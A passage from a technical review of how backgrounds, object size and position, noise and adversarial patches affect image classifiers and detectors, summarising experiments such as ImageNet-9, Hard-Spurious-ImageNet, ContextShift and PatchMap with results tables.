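Pasting an object into a photograph holds the scene fixed, but it adds sharp edges and often an unrealistic scale, such as a cat smaller than the envelope it sits on. Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021), in *Patch Shortcuts*, measured how much of the effect comes from the edges. They trained a BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches, and a ResNet-50 to tell street scenes with cars from those without. They then looked for car-free patches that the BagNet counted as strong evidence for "car". Many showed parts of buildings, plants, bins or kerbs.

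Each patch, about 2% of the picture, was copied to 198 positions in the same picture, so it matched its surroundings in scale, lighting and camera better than most pasted patches do. The table gives the mean number of positions at which the copy changed the ResNet-50's output from "no car" to "car".

| Pasted patch | Positions out of 198 |
|---|---|
| Patch that the BagNet takes for a car | 20.6 |
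| Random patch without a car | 11.9 |
| First kind of patch, filled with its average colour | 8.0 |
| First kind of patch, with its pixels shuffled | 5.3 |

About a quarter to two fifths of the effect remains when the content is removed, and more than half remains when a random piece of street is pasted instead. A flip rate measured without a control paste could therefore be badly inflated, and most of the pastes in this section have only a partial control or none.

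Neuhaus and colleagues also used an image generator to paint a cue, such as graffiti, into an existing photograph while changing the rest as little as possible. The network's label changed to the cue's class, and the pictures had no pasted edges. But the network's scores guided the painting, so these pictures share the weakness of optimised patches.

### From one network to another

Rosenzweig and colleagues chose their patches using only the BagNet, so their results on the ResNet-50 test whether a cue carries over to another network. When they pasted copies of the patches into pictures without cars, the share that the BagNet labelled "car" rose from 37% to 65%. On the ResNet-50 it rose from 10% to 20%, an increase about a third as large. "No car" is also an easy label to overturn, because the scene doesn't have to contain positive evidence for it.

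ImageNet cues also carry over between networks. Using a ResNet-18, SNAFUE found working pieces for all nine pastes that earlier researchers had reported as successful, three of them on InceptionV1. Most of the pieces it found resembled the originals. The spurious directions from the adversarially robust ResNet-50 affected every ImageNet network that Neuhaus and colleagues tested, all from 2023 or earlier, and transformers had no clear advantage over convolutional networks.

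These networks were all trained on the same images, and using different ones does help. ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset, has separate classes for several of the cues, including flags and bird feeders. A vision transformer trained on the standard thousand ImageNet classes had a mean AUC of 0.850, while the same architecture trained on ImageNet-21k had 0.931. Its mean AUC fell to 0.917 after further training on the thousand classes, which have no separate label for bird feeders.

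## The same object on black, grey, noisy and unfamiliar backgrounds

The experiments in this section keep a pasted object the same and change the background, rather than adding a cue such as a baseball or a traffic light to an unchanged scene. In most of them, the pasted object is the one the label names, such as a dog or an airplane, so a network that relies on it isn't using a shortcut. The object is also much larger than a copyright tag. The results are therefore better evidence of how much scene context affects a classifier than of how much a small spurious cue does.

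### ImageNet-9

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, grouped ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as "dog", "insect" and "vehicle", and made seven altered versions of them. The collection, ImageNet-9, has 450 test pictures for each class, and guessing would be 11.1% accurate. They used a standard program to trace the outline of each object and removed the bad cut-outs from the test set by hand.

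The table gives the accuracy of three ResNet-50s. The first was trained on ordinary pictures, the second on about four times as many, and the third only on objects pasted onto backgrounds from random classes.

| Test picture | Ordinary pictures | Four times as many | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 86.0% | 96.3% | 73.2% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 73.8% | 89.9% | 71.3% |
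| Object on black | 63.2% | 84.1% | 74.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 53.6% | 75.6% | 71.5% |
| Object on a background from the next class in the list | 48.8% | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| Background, with the object's outline filled in black | 42.2% | 55.8% | 26.7% |
| Background, with a strip of background tiled over the whole picture's object box | 40.5% | 43.6% | 14.6% |
| Background, with a black box over the object | 32.9% | 34.0% | 15.3% |

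The second row is a control for the pasting itself. The second network loses 6.4 points there even though the new background comes from the right class, so the loss must come from the cutting and pasting or from swapping one suitable background for another. With a background from a random class, the network loses another 14.3 points.

Compared with a black background, one from the right class raises accuracy by 5.8 points and one from a random class lowers it by 8.5. The additive model predicts this order if black favours neither class. A wrong background lowers accuracy by slightly more than 8.5 points, because about one in nine random backgrounds comes from the right class by chance. In the next row, where the background is always wrong, accuracy is 71.2%.

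The background alone also helps a network identify the class. When the object was covered with tiled background, the second network still chose the right class 43.6% of the time, compared with 17.8% for a ResNet-50 trained on all thousand ImageNet classes. The ResNet-50's accuracy also dropped less when right-class backgrounds were replaced with random-class ones, by 6.0 points compared with 14.3 for the second network. Xiao and colleagues tested two explanations for this difference. Splitting the nine classes into 144 finer ones reduced the drop by only 2.3 points, and adding more pictures barely changed it, so the cause is still unknown.

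They also conclude that the first network requires the background to classify about 35% of the pictures correctly. This figure is the share of pictures that the network gets right when they are whole but wrong when the object is pasted onto one random background. "Requires" seems too strong, because a random background is usually evidence for another class, which is different from having no background. The network also loses 12 points even when the new background comes from the right class.

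### The worst background for each object

For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier output the background's class. This shows that the scene can override the object, but not that it usually does, because the researchers searched for a suitable background separately for each object. A long search can succeed even if each background rarely changes the label. If each background had an independent 1% chance of overturning an object's label, a search through 200 of them would succeed for about 87% of the objects.

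For 66.6% of non-insect objects, at least one background from an insect picture made the classifier label the object "insect". The single most effective background did this for up to 52% of them. Only a few insect backgrounds reached high rates, and most did far worse.

A background that works on half of all objects is still remarkable, and luck with one image can't explain it. But the rows with random backgrounds are a better guide to the typical scene, and in those rows the second network still recognised about three objects in four.

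### Eight objects on eight backgrounds

The averages in ImageNet-9 mix easy and hard combinations of object and background. Karl Li (2026) separated them in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*. Li took objects and backgrounds from Common Objects in Context (COCO), a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. Li cut out 100 objects for each of eight labels, scaled them to the same length, centred them, and pasted each one onto eight kinds of background and onto flat grey. Each background crop showed almost entirely one material, such as grass or sea.

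Forty ImageNet classifiers labelled the pictures. They included convolutional networks, vision transformers and mixtures of the two, with ImageNet accuracies from 63.1% to 88.9%. Li sorted them by accuracy, paired adjacent ones, and flipped a coin to put one of each pair in a selection half and the other in an evaluation half. The table gives the selection half's average change in accuracy from the grey background, in percentage points, for six of the objects and five of the backgrounds.

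| Object | Sky | Concrete wall | Grass | Sea | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | −5.5 | −26.9 | −44.1 | −36.5 | −51.3 |
| Cat | −6.2 | −2.0 | −23.9 | −23.7 | −13.5 |
| Car | −12.1 | −21.0 | −18.9 | −9.4 | −14.6 |
| Truck | −0.5 | −14.8 | −18.9 | −21.4 | −6.5 |
| Train | −2.1 | +1.0 | −3.6 | −3.8 | +1.3 |
| Dog | −0.4 | −1.6 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −2.1 |

A building background lowers the score for airplanes by 51.3 points and for dogs by 2.1, so no single number describes its effect on all objects. Across all 64 combinations, a real background lowers the score by about 11 points on average. None reliably gives a higher score than grey, not even sky behind an airplane. In ImageNet-9, however, a background from the right class was better than black. The networks there had learned only nine broad classes and relied more on backgrounds, which may explain the difference. Li's backgrounds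 also show only one material each, so there is no runway under the airplane.

Unfamiliarity explains only some of the table. Cats do well in front of concrete walls, which appear in 45% of COCO's cat photographs, and badly on grass, which appears in 5%. Trucks do badly on the sea, which appears in 2%. But 37% of the airplane photographs contain a building, and that is the worst combination of all. (A terminal on the horizon counts as a building here, and it looks little like a façade that fills the picture.)

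Part of the gap between airplanes and dogs probably comes from the scoring. A classifier's score for "dog" is its total probability for 118 ImageNet classes, while "airplane" has only one class. The answer is whichever of the eight labels has the highest score. This would favor dogs when a strange picture leads a network to spread low probabilities across many classes. If every dog class got 0.05%, "dog" would score 5.9% and beat "airplane" at 5%.

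The same rule also prevents the answer from being a scene label. If a network gives "palace" 80% and "airplane" 10%, the answer is still "airplane" as long as each of the other seven object labels gets less. The table therefore measures how much a background disturbs the choice among eight objects, and it would miss many pictures for which the network's top label is the building.

### The hardest pairing

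A test set needs a rule for which background goes with which object. In Li's study, a pairing gives each of the eight object labels a different background label, so there are 8 × 7 × 6 × … × 1 = 40,320 possible pairings. Li added up the eight effects for each pairing and called the one with the lowest sum the hardest. It puts airplanes on buildings, trucks on the sea, cats on grass, buses on concrete walls, horses on snow, trains on trees, cars on clouds and dogs on sky.

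The control is a set of 200 random pairings that all use the same objects and background crops equally often, so only the combinations differ. This is stricter than using a grey background because it keeps the difficulty of each object and each background fixed.

The lowest of 40,320 sums will look low partly by luck. On the original photographs, the evaluation half was 7.4 points less accurate on the hardest pairing than on the random ones, but a cautious lower limit on that loss, allowing for the search, is only 1.3 points. Li therefore repeated the test with 1,600 new photographs. For the 14 held-out classifiers that passed a further check, accuracy fell from 50.3% on the random pairings to 43.7% on the hardest, a loss of 6.6 points with a lower limit of 4.2. All 20 held-out classifiers together lost 6.9 points, and they lost 7.1 on a third set of photographs.

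The loss is real, but two combinations account for about 70% of it. On the new photographs, airplanes on buildings lost 22.9 points compared with airplanes in the random pairings, and trucks on the sea lost 13.9. When Li removed both objects and both backgrounds and chose the hardest pairing of the rest, the loss was 3.0 points, with a lower limit of only 0.6.

Classifiers with low ImageNet accuracy generally lost the most. VGG-16 lost 11.5 points on the new photographs, while the much more accurate FocalNet-B lost 1.8. The 15 evaluation classifiers trained only on the standard ImageNet collection lost 2.5 points more than the 5 trained on additional data.

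### Pasting an object back where it came from

Li's compositing check measures the effect of pasting by putting each object back over its own surroundings. The result looks almost the same as the original photograph but has gone through the same blending as every other composite. Li leaves a classifier out of the main result if its number of correct answers on 800 such pictures differs by more than 8 from its number on the originals.

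On the new photographs, the check excluded 6 of the 20 held-out classifiers. Four of these had become more accurate after pasting. PoolFormer-S24, for example, lost 9 correct answers and gained 26. Perhaps the extra resizing removed fine detail that had caused errors.

The check measures only the net change, so gains and losses can cancel out. A classifier that passed could have lost as many as 11 correct answers and gained as many as 16. The check also can't reproduce the most conspicuous feature of a real composite, which is the mismatch in light and colour across the pasted edge. An airplane pasted in front of a brick wall has this mismatch, but one pasted back into its own sky doesn't.

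Li dealt with part of this problem by blurring the edges or trimming them by one pixel, which changed the loss on the hardest pairing by no more than 0.3 points. The random pairings also contain mismatched edges, so the edges can explain the loss only if they are worse in the hardest pairings.

### Noise behind the object and noise on it

In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022), Moayeri, Pope and colleagues kept the original backgrounds, added the same random noise to either the background or the object, and compared how much accuracy fell. Their dataset, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes, with an outline of every object. They kept each pretrained network fixed and trained a new last layer for the ten classes, after which all the networks exceeded 90% accuracy on pictures without noise.

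The noise changes each pixel by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. The researchers used seven strengths, with standard deviations from 12% to 82% of the full brightness range, and ten random draws for each picture and strength. To compare networks that cope differently with noise in general, they defined relative foreground sensitivity:

RFS = [a(bg) − a(fg)] / [2 × min(ā, 1 − ā)]

Here a(bg) is the accuracy with noise in the background, a(fg) is the accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is their average. The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average, so RFS runs from −1 to 1. Accuracies of 90% and 70% give an RFS of 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. Accuracies of 60% and 40% have the same gap but give 0.2 / 1.0 = 0.2.

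On average, noise on the object did more harm than noise in the background, but there were many exceptions, which depended strongly on the class. For ships, background noise often did more harm, and heatmaps often highlighted water and coasts.

ResNets trained to resist tiny, deliberately chosen disturbances had the lowest RFS, so they depended relatively more on the background than ordinary ResNets did. Such training can make a network harder to fool with invisible changes but easier to disturb with visible changes outside the object. As the noise grew stronger, vision transformers became relatively less sensitive to the background, while the RFS of ResNets stayed about the same. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers can shift their attention away from a corrupted region. This would fit how self-attention works, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

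At lower strengths, noise leaves the background scene visible, so it weakens the evidence the scene provides and also adds a pattern of its own. The measured harm combines both effects. The background is often larger than the object and so receives more noise in total, but equalizing the total gave similar results.

### Plain colours, gradients and noise

*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) compared how much three kinds of empty background disturb a network, although it tested detectors rather than classifiers. A detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels the box, so it can fail by finding nothing, whereas a classifier always has to choose a label.

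The researchers took 4,952 COCO photographs and replaced everything except the objects with a plain colour, a smooth gradient or low-frequency noise, which looks like soft blotches. The table gives averages over five detectors and several variants of each background. Average precision is a summary score that rewards finding objects and penalises false boxes.

| Background | Average precision, relative to the original | Missed objects | False boxes | All boxes |
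|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain colour | 0.95 | +13% | −41% | −16% |
| Smooth gradient | 0.91 | +20% | −37% | −17% |
| Low-frequency noise | 0.82 | +32% | −52% | −28% |

The detectors missed more objects on every kind of background, and the most on noise. They also drew fewer false boxes, probably because a blank background contains little that resembles an object. The summary score understates the harm because the drop in false boxes partly offsets the missed objects. Results varied widely between detectors. On plain colours, Faster R-CNN missed 43% more objects, while YOLO26M missed 3% fewer.

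Zlotnikov and colleagues separated objects that a detector missed from objects it found with low confidence by counting how often it produced any box that roughly fitted the object, regardless of confidence. Artificial noise backgrounds caused both problems. They reduced the share of objects with such a box by 8.4%, or 22% for small objects, and reduced the confidence of the remaining boxes by 6.3%.

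The researchers also pasted objects onto real scenes, which they ranked by how well each scene suits the object. Their measure is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI = log₂[P(object and scene) / (P(object) × P(scene))] / −log₂ P(object and scene)

The NPMI of an object and a scene is 0 when they occur together as often as chance predicts, positive when they do so more often, and negative when less often. If an object appears in 10% of photographs and a scene in 1%, chance predicts that they will appear together in 0.1%. If they actually appear together in 0.5%, the NPMI is 2.32 / 7.64, or about 0.30. The NPMI is 0.87 for pizza in a pizzeria and −0.18 for pizza in a Zen garden.

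Compared with the original photograph, the share of objects with a fitting box fell by 22.5% in the least suitable fifth of the scenes, 3.6% in the middle fifth and 9.9% in the most suitable fifth. The drop was largest in unfamiliar scenes, as expected, but it was larger in the most familiar scenes than in the middle fifth. The researchers suggest that a highly typical scene creates narrow expectations about light, scale and position, which a pasted object violates.

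Unedited photographs showed the same pattern more weakly. Average precision was 23 to 35% lower for the least suitable fifth than for the middle fifth, and 6 to 14% lower for the most suitable fifth. This is useful support because these pictures have no pasted edges, but it isn't conclusive, since each fifth contains different objects and some may be harder to detect.

### A few pixels on a blank canvas

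The objects in these tests are large. The closest test of very small cues on a blank canvas comes from Carter, Jain and colleagues, in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021), who looked for the fewest pixels that still produce a confident label. For CIFAR-10 pictures they used a procedure called backward selection:

1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn and record how much the network's confidence in its label falls.
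2. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss matters least.
3. Repeat until only a chosen number of pixels remain.

The researchers replaced masked pixels with the average value over all the pictures, so the masked area is a dull colour rather than black. ImageNet pictures have many more pixels, so for these they used a faster version of the method that masks many pixels at once.

A ResNet-18 trained on whole pictures was 94.8% accurate when shown only a selected 5% of the pixels (about 51 of 1,024), compared with 95.2% on whole pictures. With a random 5%, it was 10.1% accurate, which is chance. Four people who tried to classify pictures reduced to 5% of their pixels were right 19.2% of the time. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed on average only 9.1% of a picture to be at least 90% confident. The pixels it needed often lay outside the object. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for street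 signs they were sky.

A few pixels can therefore be enough when no others support a different class. The CIFAR-10 networks were slightly more confident on 5% of the pixels than on the whole picture, by 1 to 4 percentage points. This is not surprising, because the procedure keeps the most useful pixels and removes any that support another class.

However, the procedure chose these pixels separately for each picture and each network, so they are not cues in the same sense as a copyright tag. In this respect they resemble an optimised patch, which is made to suit one network. When Carter and colleagues tested one ResNet-18 on pixels chosen for another trained on the same data, its accuracy was only 25.8%.

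They then trained new networks on the selected pixels alone, and these reached 95.0% accuracy on test pictures reduced in the same way. They conclude that the pixels carry real statistical patterns in the dataset. The selection procedure may instead explain part of the result, because it kept pixels that preserved the first network's answer for the whole picture. The arrangement of those pixels could then reveal that answer to a second network, even if the pixels would be poor evidence by themselves.

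None of these five studies tests the same small learned cue on a blank canvas, on noise and in a cluttered scene. Testing the horse tag this way, for instance, would show whether it adds the same amount to the margin while the opposing evidence grows, as the additive model predicts, or whether the surroundings change how much it adds.

### Is black neutral?

Results on ImageNet-9 suggest that covering an object with a black box doesn't remove all information about it, because the box still reveals the object's size and shape. Xiao and colleagues tested this with a network trained only on objects against black, so it had no backgrounds to learn from. It still scored about 23% on pictures with the object blacked out, twice the rate of guessing. Blacking out the object's exact outline reveals more than a box does. A network with four times as many training pictures scored 55.8% with the outline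 and 34.0% with the box.

Covering the box with tiled background instead of black raises accuracy from 34.0% to 43.6%. But the tiles also add more background, which may itself be evidence for the class, so the 9.6-point difference doesn't isolate the harm done by black.

When Moayeri and colleagues replaced backgrounds with grey, transformers lost little accuracy. The ResNets that lost the most were those trained to resist tiny disturbances and those trained by SimCLR, a method that learns from pictures without labels. When the researchers trained a new last layer on the greyed pictures, only the transformers' features allowed high accuracy. A new last layer could have corrected for grey if it had only added a constant amount to each logit, so grey apparently also changed the ResNets' features of the object. Subtracting the logits of an empty grey picture would therefore probably not fully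 correct for the background in these networks.

An experimenter who wants to measure a cue's effect without conflicting scene context would benefit from testing it on several blank backgrounds and checking that the results are consistent.

### Replacing backgrounds in training

If networks rely on backgrounds because backgrounds predict the label, randomizing the backgrounds during training should help, and the last column of the ImageNet-9 table confirms that it does. The network trained on random backgrounds scored between 71.1% and 74.9% on all five kinds of picture that contain the object, whatever the background. On objects against random backgrounds it scored 71.5%, compared with 53.6% for the network trained on the same number of ordinary pictures. On tiled backgrounds without the object, accuracy fell from 40.5% to 14.6%, which is close to guessing.

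Training on randomised backgrounds lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 86.0% to 73.2%. Most of this loss probably comes from training on cut-outs rather than from losing the background as a clue. Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class, which kept the clue, and it scored 75.0% on unaltered pictures. Randomising the backgrounds therefore lowered accuracy by less than 2 points beyond the effect of the cut-outs.

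Training on objects against black did not have the same benefit. That network scored 84.2% on new objects against black but only 35.9% on objects against random backgrounds, because its training pictures had no scenes for it to learn to ignore. Backgrounds also have to be mixed at random, since a consistently wrong background still predicts the class. A network whose training pictures always showed the next class's background learned to associate each background with the wrong class, and scored 8.2% on tiled backgrounds alone, which is below chance.

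Adding altered pictures to the ordinary training pictures seems to avoid the loss in performance on clean pictures. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained a YOLO detector on COCO plus about 11,000 extra pictures, or 9% of the total. They tested five alterations separately: swapping the background, and shrinking, enlarging, rotating or moving an object. All five improved average precision on 990 unaltered test pictures, by 1.1 to 2.6%, and reduced missed objects by 8.9 to 21.1%.

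Changing the object's size or position also helped, so the gain can't come only from swapping backgrounds. The comparison detector had no extra training pictures. The researchers argue that repeating ordinary pictures would not have helped, but training a detector with 11,000 plain repeats would have settled the question.

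## How size and position decide between a pasted object and its background

Li pasted every object at one fixed size, so that only the background varied. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, also varied the object's size and position. Their test set, Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, comes from ImageNet's validation pictures. They cut out the rectangle that people had drawn around each object and used a program to fill the hole with plausible surroundings, a step called inpainting. They then resized the cut-out to 56, 84 or 112 pixels on a side and pasted it in the centre or top right corner of a background 224 pixels wide, either the object's own inpainted background or a random one. Each of the twelve combinations of size, position and background has 50 pictures for every ImageNet class.

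The label names the object, so a correct answer on a random background means that the pasted region outweighed the background. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 and of a vision transformer (ViT) that was pretrained to match web images with captions.

| Network | Object's side | Share of picture | Centre, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, own background | Corner, random background |
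|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56 pixels | 1/16 | 38.6% | 8.7% | 32.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 84 pixels | 9/64 | 56.5% | 28.4% | 52.5% | 27.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 112 pixels | 1/4 | 65.9% | 46.6% | 64.2% | 46.6% |
| ViT | 56 pixels | 1/16 | 44.8% | 7.2% | 39.4% | 5.6% |
| ViT | 84 pixels | 9/64 | 63.7% | 28.6% | 58.8% | 25.5% |
| ViT | 112 pixels | 1/4 | 71.3% | 46.4% | 70.5% | 47.9% |

The background has 15 times the area of a 56-pixel object, about 6 times that of an 84-pixel object and 3 times that of a 112-pixel object. In the additive model, if every part of the background counts equally against the object's class, the object's evidence has to be that many times stronger per unit of area to determine the prediction. For centred objects, ResNet-50's accuracy on random backgrounds was 23% of its accuracy on their own backgrounds at 56 pixels, 50% at 84 pixels and 71% at 112 pixels.

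The transformer classifies ordinary pictures more accurately, at 81.9% against 76.1%, and still leads by 5 to 7 points when centred objects have their own backgrounds. The lead disappears on random backgrounds, so some of the transformer's advantage seems to depend on a suitable scene.

### Backgrounds with strong links to another class

A random background may be a blurry wall that points to nothing in particular. For a second version of the test, Fatima and colleagues chose backgrounds from ten classes that a ConvNeXt network often recognised with the object removed, including "gondola", "volleyball" and "geyser". They pasted objects from ten classes that depend little on background, nine of them dog breeds and the other a box turtle. These are ConvNeXt's results:

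| Object's side | Random background, centre | Random background, corner | Strongly linked background, centre | Strongly linked background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 pixels | 20.2% | 15.0% | 8.2% | 1.0% |
| 84 pixels | 50.8% | 46.5% | 27.0% | 11.4% |
| 112 pixels | 67.4% | 60.9% | 45.4% | 17.0% |

The two versions use different objects, but ConvNeXt recognised similar shares of them when they were centred at 112 pixels on their own backgrounds (79.8% in the first version and 83.2% in the second). The drop from 67.4% to 45.4% therefore comes mostly from the backgrounds. ConvNeXt's predictions guided the choice of backgrounds, but the effect also appears in MViTv2, a vision transformer, whose accuracy fell even further at this size, from 48.0% to 18.4%.

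These figures are accuracies, so they don't show how often the network switched from the object's class to the background's. Fatima and colleagues show single pictures in which it did, such as a goldfish classified as "sea lion" when it shrank from 112 to 84 pixels, but they don't report a rate. Some of the errors may therefore be third classes that neither the object nor the scene suggests.

### What a grey background would add

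The 30-point gap at 56 pixels reflects both the harm done by a wrong scene and the help given by an object's own background. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, removed the objects from ImageNet pictures, checked the inpainting by eye, and found that six networks still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing among a thousand classes. The original backgrounds in Hard-Spurious-ImageNet may help the networks even more, because its inpainting removes only objects marked with a rectangle, so a second, unmarked goldfish would stay in the first one's background.

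The rectangles are another complication, since each one brings a strip of its original scene along. Fatima and colleagues repeated the test with outlines traced by a program. For centred objects at 112 pixels, ConvNeXt's accuracy fell from 79.8% to 67.8% on the objects' own backgrounds and from 67.4% to 42.9% on random ones, so the gap doubled from about 12 points to 25. They blame poor outlines, especially of thin objects such as insects. Poor outlines would explain a loss on both backgrounds. The larger loss on random ones suggests that the strip of original scene had been helping there, although a damaged object may also be easier for a wrong scene to beat. (At 56 pixels the gap narrowed from 39 points to 32, perhaps because accuracy on random backgrounds had little room left to fall.)

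Small objects are also harder to recognise on any background, because shrinking removes detail. When a centred object shrank from 112 to 56 pixels, ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 27 points on the object's own background and by 38 points on a random one. The difference is larger in odds. Going from 56 to 112 pixels multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3 on the object's own background and by about 9 on a random one. Size therefore seems to matter more when the background doesn't match the object, although part of the difference could arise because an object's own background helps the model recognise it when it is small.

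Testing objects of each size on a plain grey background would show how much their own backgrounds help recognition and how much random ones hurt it. Suppose ResNet-50 recognised 25% of the 56-pixel objects on grey. Their own backgrounds would then add 13.6 points and random ones would subtract 16.3. If it recognised only 12% on grey, their own backgrounds would add 26.6 points and random ones would subtract 3.3. In that case, most of the gap would come from losing the help of the original background, and very little from the wrong scene overriding the object.

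Published tests have put objects on blank backgrounds, but not over a range of object sizes. Li used a grey background and a single size. Bersch and colleagues put cut-out objects on black, white and noise backgrounds, which lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 points compared with the original pictures. The three backgrounds gave similar results for all 35 networks they tested, so the loss is less likely to be due to a peculiarity of one background.

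In *SI-Score*, Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) pasted 614 objects onto nature photographs without prominent objects, at every size from 1% to 100% of the picture. Of two ResNet-50s that differed only in how they rescale their features, one was better on small objects and the other on objects that filled at least 40% of the picture. Accuracy averaged over all sizes would hide this difference. An uncluttered landscape competes less with the pasted object than a random ImageNet background does, but it isn't neutral.

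### Outvoted or never recognised

A background could override a pasted object because its evidence outweighs the object's, as in the additive model, or because it changes how the network processes the object. Bersch and colleagues examined this in a vision transformer. They pasted objects onto backgrounds from increasingly dissimilar classes, measuring similarity by how closely the classes' last-layer weights matched in ten networks. The objects filled about a tenth of the picture on average. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points between the most and least similar backgrounds, depending on the network. Differences in object size explained less than half a point of the average 14.5-point fall.

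For 75,000 of these composites, the researchers estimated which class each patch of the transformer supported just before the final decision. In some wrong answers, many patches still supported the object, so either the patches supporting other classes outweighed them or the final decision didn't use their evidence. The number of these errors changed only modestly as the backgrounds became less similar. In most of the extra errors, few patches supported the object. The additive model doesn't predict this, but self-attention may have mixed information from the scene into the object's patches.

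A procedure that re-processed the patches and re-ranked the candidate classes recovered some of the unused evidence. It raised accuracy by 5.7 points, though this was measured on the same pictures that the researchers had analysed. It corrected about nine answers for each one it made wrong.

### Moving the object to the corner

Position matters less than size in the ResNet-50 results. When a 56-pixel object moved from the centre to the corner, the network lost 6.1 points on the object's own background and 1.7 on a random one. With a 112-pixel object on a random background, it lost nothing. Position should have little effect on a network that averages its final feature map. Moving the 112-pixel object also matters less because, even in the corner of a 224-pixel picture, it still reaches the centre.

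Training can make position matter more. Fatima and colleagues tested another ResNet-50, trained with heavier augmentation (random changes to the training pictures, such as erasing parts or mixing two pictures). It was 4 points more accurate on ordinary pictures, but on random backgrounds it recognised 13.2% of the 56-pixel objects in the centre and only 4.5% in the corner. At 112 pixels the figures were 45.1% and 36.4%. The researchers suggest that augmentation may highlight spurious features. A general increase in reliance on the background can't fully explain the results, because accuracy on centred objects rose at the two smaller sizes.

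In *ForAug*, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) placed shrunken objects in each cell of a 3 by 3 grid. Accuracy in the eight outer cells was on average 24% lower than in the central cell for a ResNet-50, and 18 to 23% lower for six standard vision transformers. These drops are relative, so 50% accuracy in the centre would become about 38% for the ResNet-50. The networks seem to have learned this bias from ImageNet, where most photographs have their subject in the middle.

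Yung and colleagues tested 441 positions with objects that filled 20% of the picture. Near the edges, vision transformers lost a smaller share of their best accuracy than ResNets with similar ImageNet accuracy. At the outermost positions, up to three quarters of an object could lie outside the picture, so this result partly reflects how well networks recognise incomplete objects. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that, on the same set of pictures, ResNets became less sensitive to position and size with more pretraining data.

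The position results for objects may not apply to cues that have a regular place, such as a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. That corner is a poor position for a network that has learned to detect centred objects, but the tag always appeared there in training, while these tests moved objects away from their usual positions.

### Training on small objects

Most objects evidently remain recognisable at 56 pixels. After Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of pictures from all twelve combinations, it recognised 62.3% of the centred 56-pixel objects on their own backgrounds and 54.6% on random ones, a gap of only about 8 points. Training would not have helped much if the objects were simply too small to recognise.

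The new accuracy on random backgrounds may overstate how well the network ignores the background. The researchers seem to have always drawn a class's random backgrounds from the same other class. If the training and test pictures share these pairings, the network could have learned which wrong background goes with which object, as one of the ImageNet-9 networks did.

Nauen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a new background, size and position for each object every time they used it in training. They trained ten network designs three times each, with and without these images, and tested them on Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. For centred 56-pixel objects on random backgrounds, accuracy rose from 10.3% to 22.7% for a small vision transformer and from 23.0% to 27.4% for a ResNet-50. Accuracy on the objects' own backgrounds also rose, to 49.4% and 52.3%, so both models were still about 25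 points less accurate on random backgrounds.

### Patches with more evidence per pixel

An ordinary object that fills a sixteenth of the picture usually doesn't override the background, but a patch optimised to trigger a particular class can make up for a small area. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) tested patches for the class "toaster" on five ImageNet networks, placing them at random in 400 pictures for each patch size. Larger patches succeeded more often in making the networks choose "toaster", and the patches did much better than a photograph of a real toaster at the same scale. The paper gives these rates only as curves.

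"Adversarial Patch" also tested a patch printed as a sticker and placed on a table next to a banana. VGG-16's output went from 97% "banana" to 99% "toaster". "Toaster" can have had at most 3% before, so its log-odds rose by at least 8. The sticker didn't cover the banana, so it must have changed the output by adding evidence for "toaster". This was only one demonstration, however.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) tested patches from 8 to 128 pixels wide on an ImageNet ResNet. Larger patches caused more changes to the intended class and more errors of other kinds. From 64 pixels upwards, nearly every attempt produced the intended class. A 64-pixel patch covers about 8% of the area of a picture 224 pixels wide. That is slightly more than the share covered by the objects on random backgrounds, which ResNet-50 recognised 8.7% of the time. The networks and pictures differ, but the gap in success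 rates is too large for area to explain.

The largest test of position is PatchMap, from *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025). The researchers pasted ten published patches across the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, at three sizes and on a fine grid of positions. The table gives the share of pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified after the paste, among those it had classified correctly before.

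| Patch's intended class | Share of picture | Random place | Over the object | Best place for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 5.0% | 39% | 46% | 84% |
| Plate | 1.2% | 19% | 21% | 79% |
| Plate | 0.2% | not reported | not reported | 69% |
| Electric guitar | 5.0% | 32% | 36% | 94% |
| Electric guitar | 1.2% | 19% | 22% | 82% |
| Electric guitar | 0.2% | not reported | not reported | 71% |

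When placed at random, a patch with a quarter of the area fooled the network about half as often. The rates in the last column barely change with size, but a success there means only that at least one of thousands of places worked. They are therefore weak evidence about a typical paste, as are results from searching for the worst background for each object. The smallest patch, 10 pixels wide, covers 0.2% of the picture (the paper gives 2%).

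Kimhi and colleagues count any wrong label as a success, even when a guitar patch makes the classifier label a dog "cat". They also don't compare their patches with a plain square, so some of the errors, perhaps many in the last column, may come from hiding an important detail such as an eye. Patches over the object did 2 to 7 points better than patches at random places, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

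### Covering the object or adding evidence

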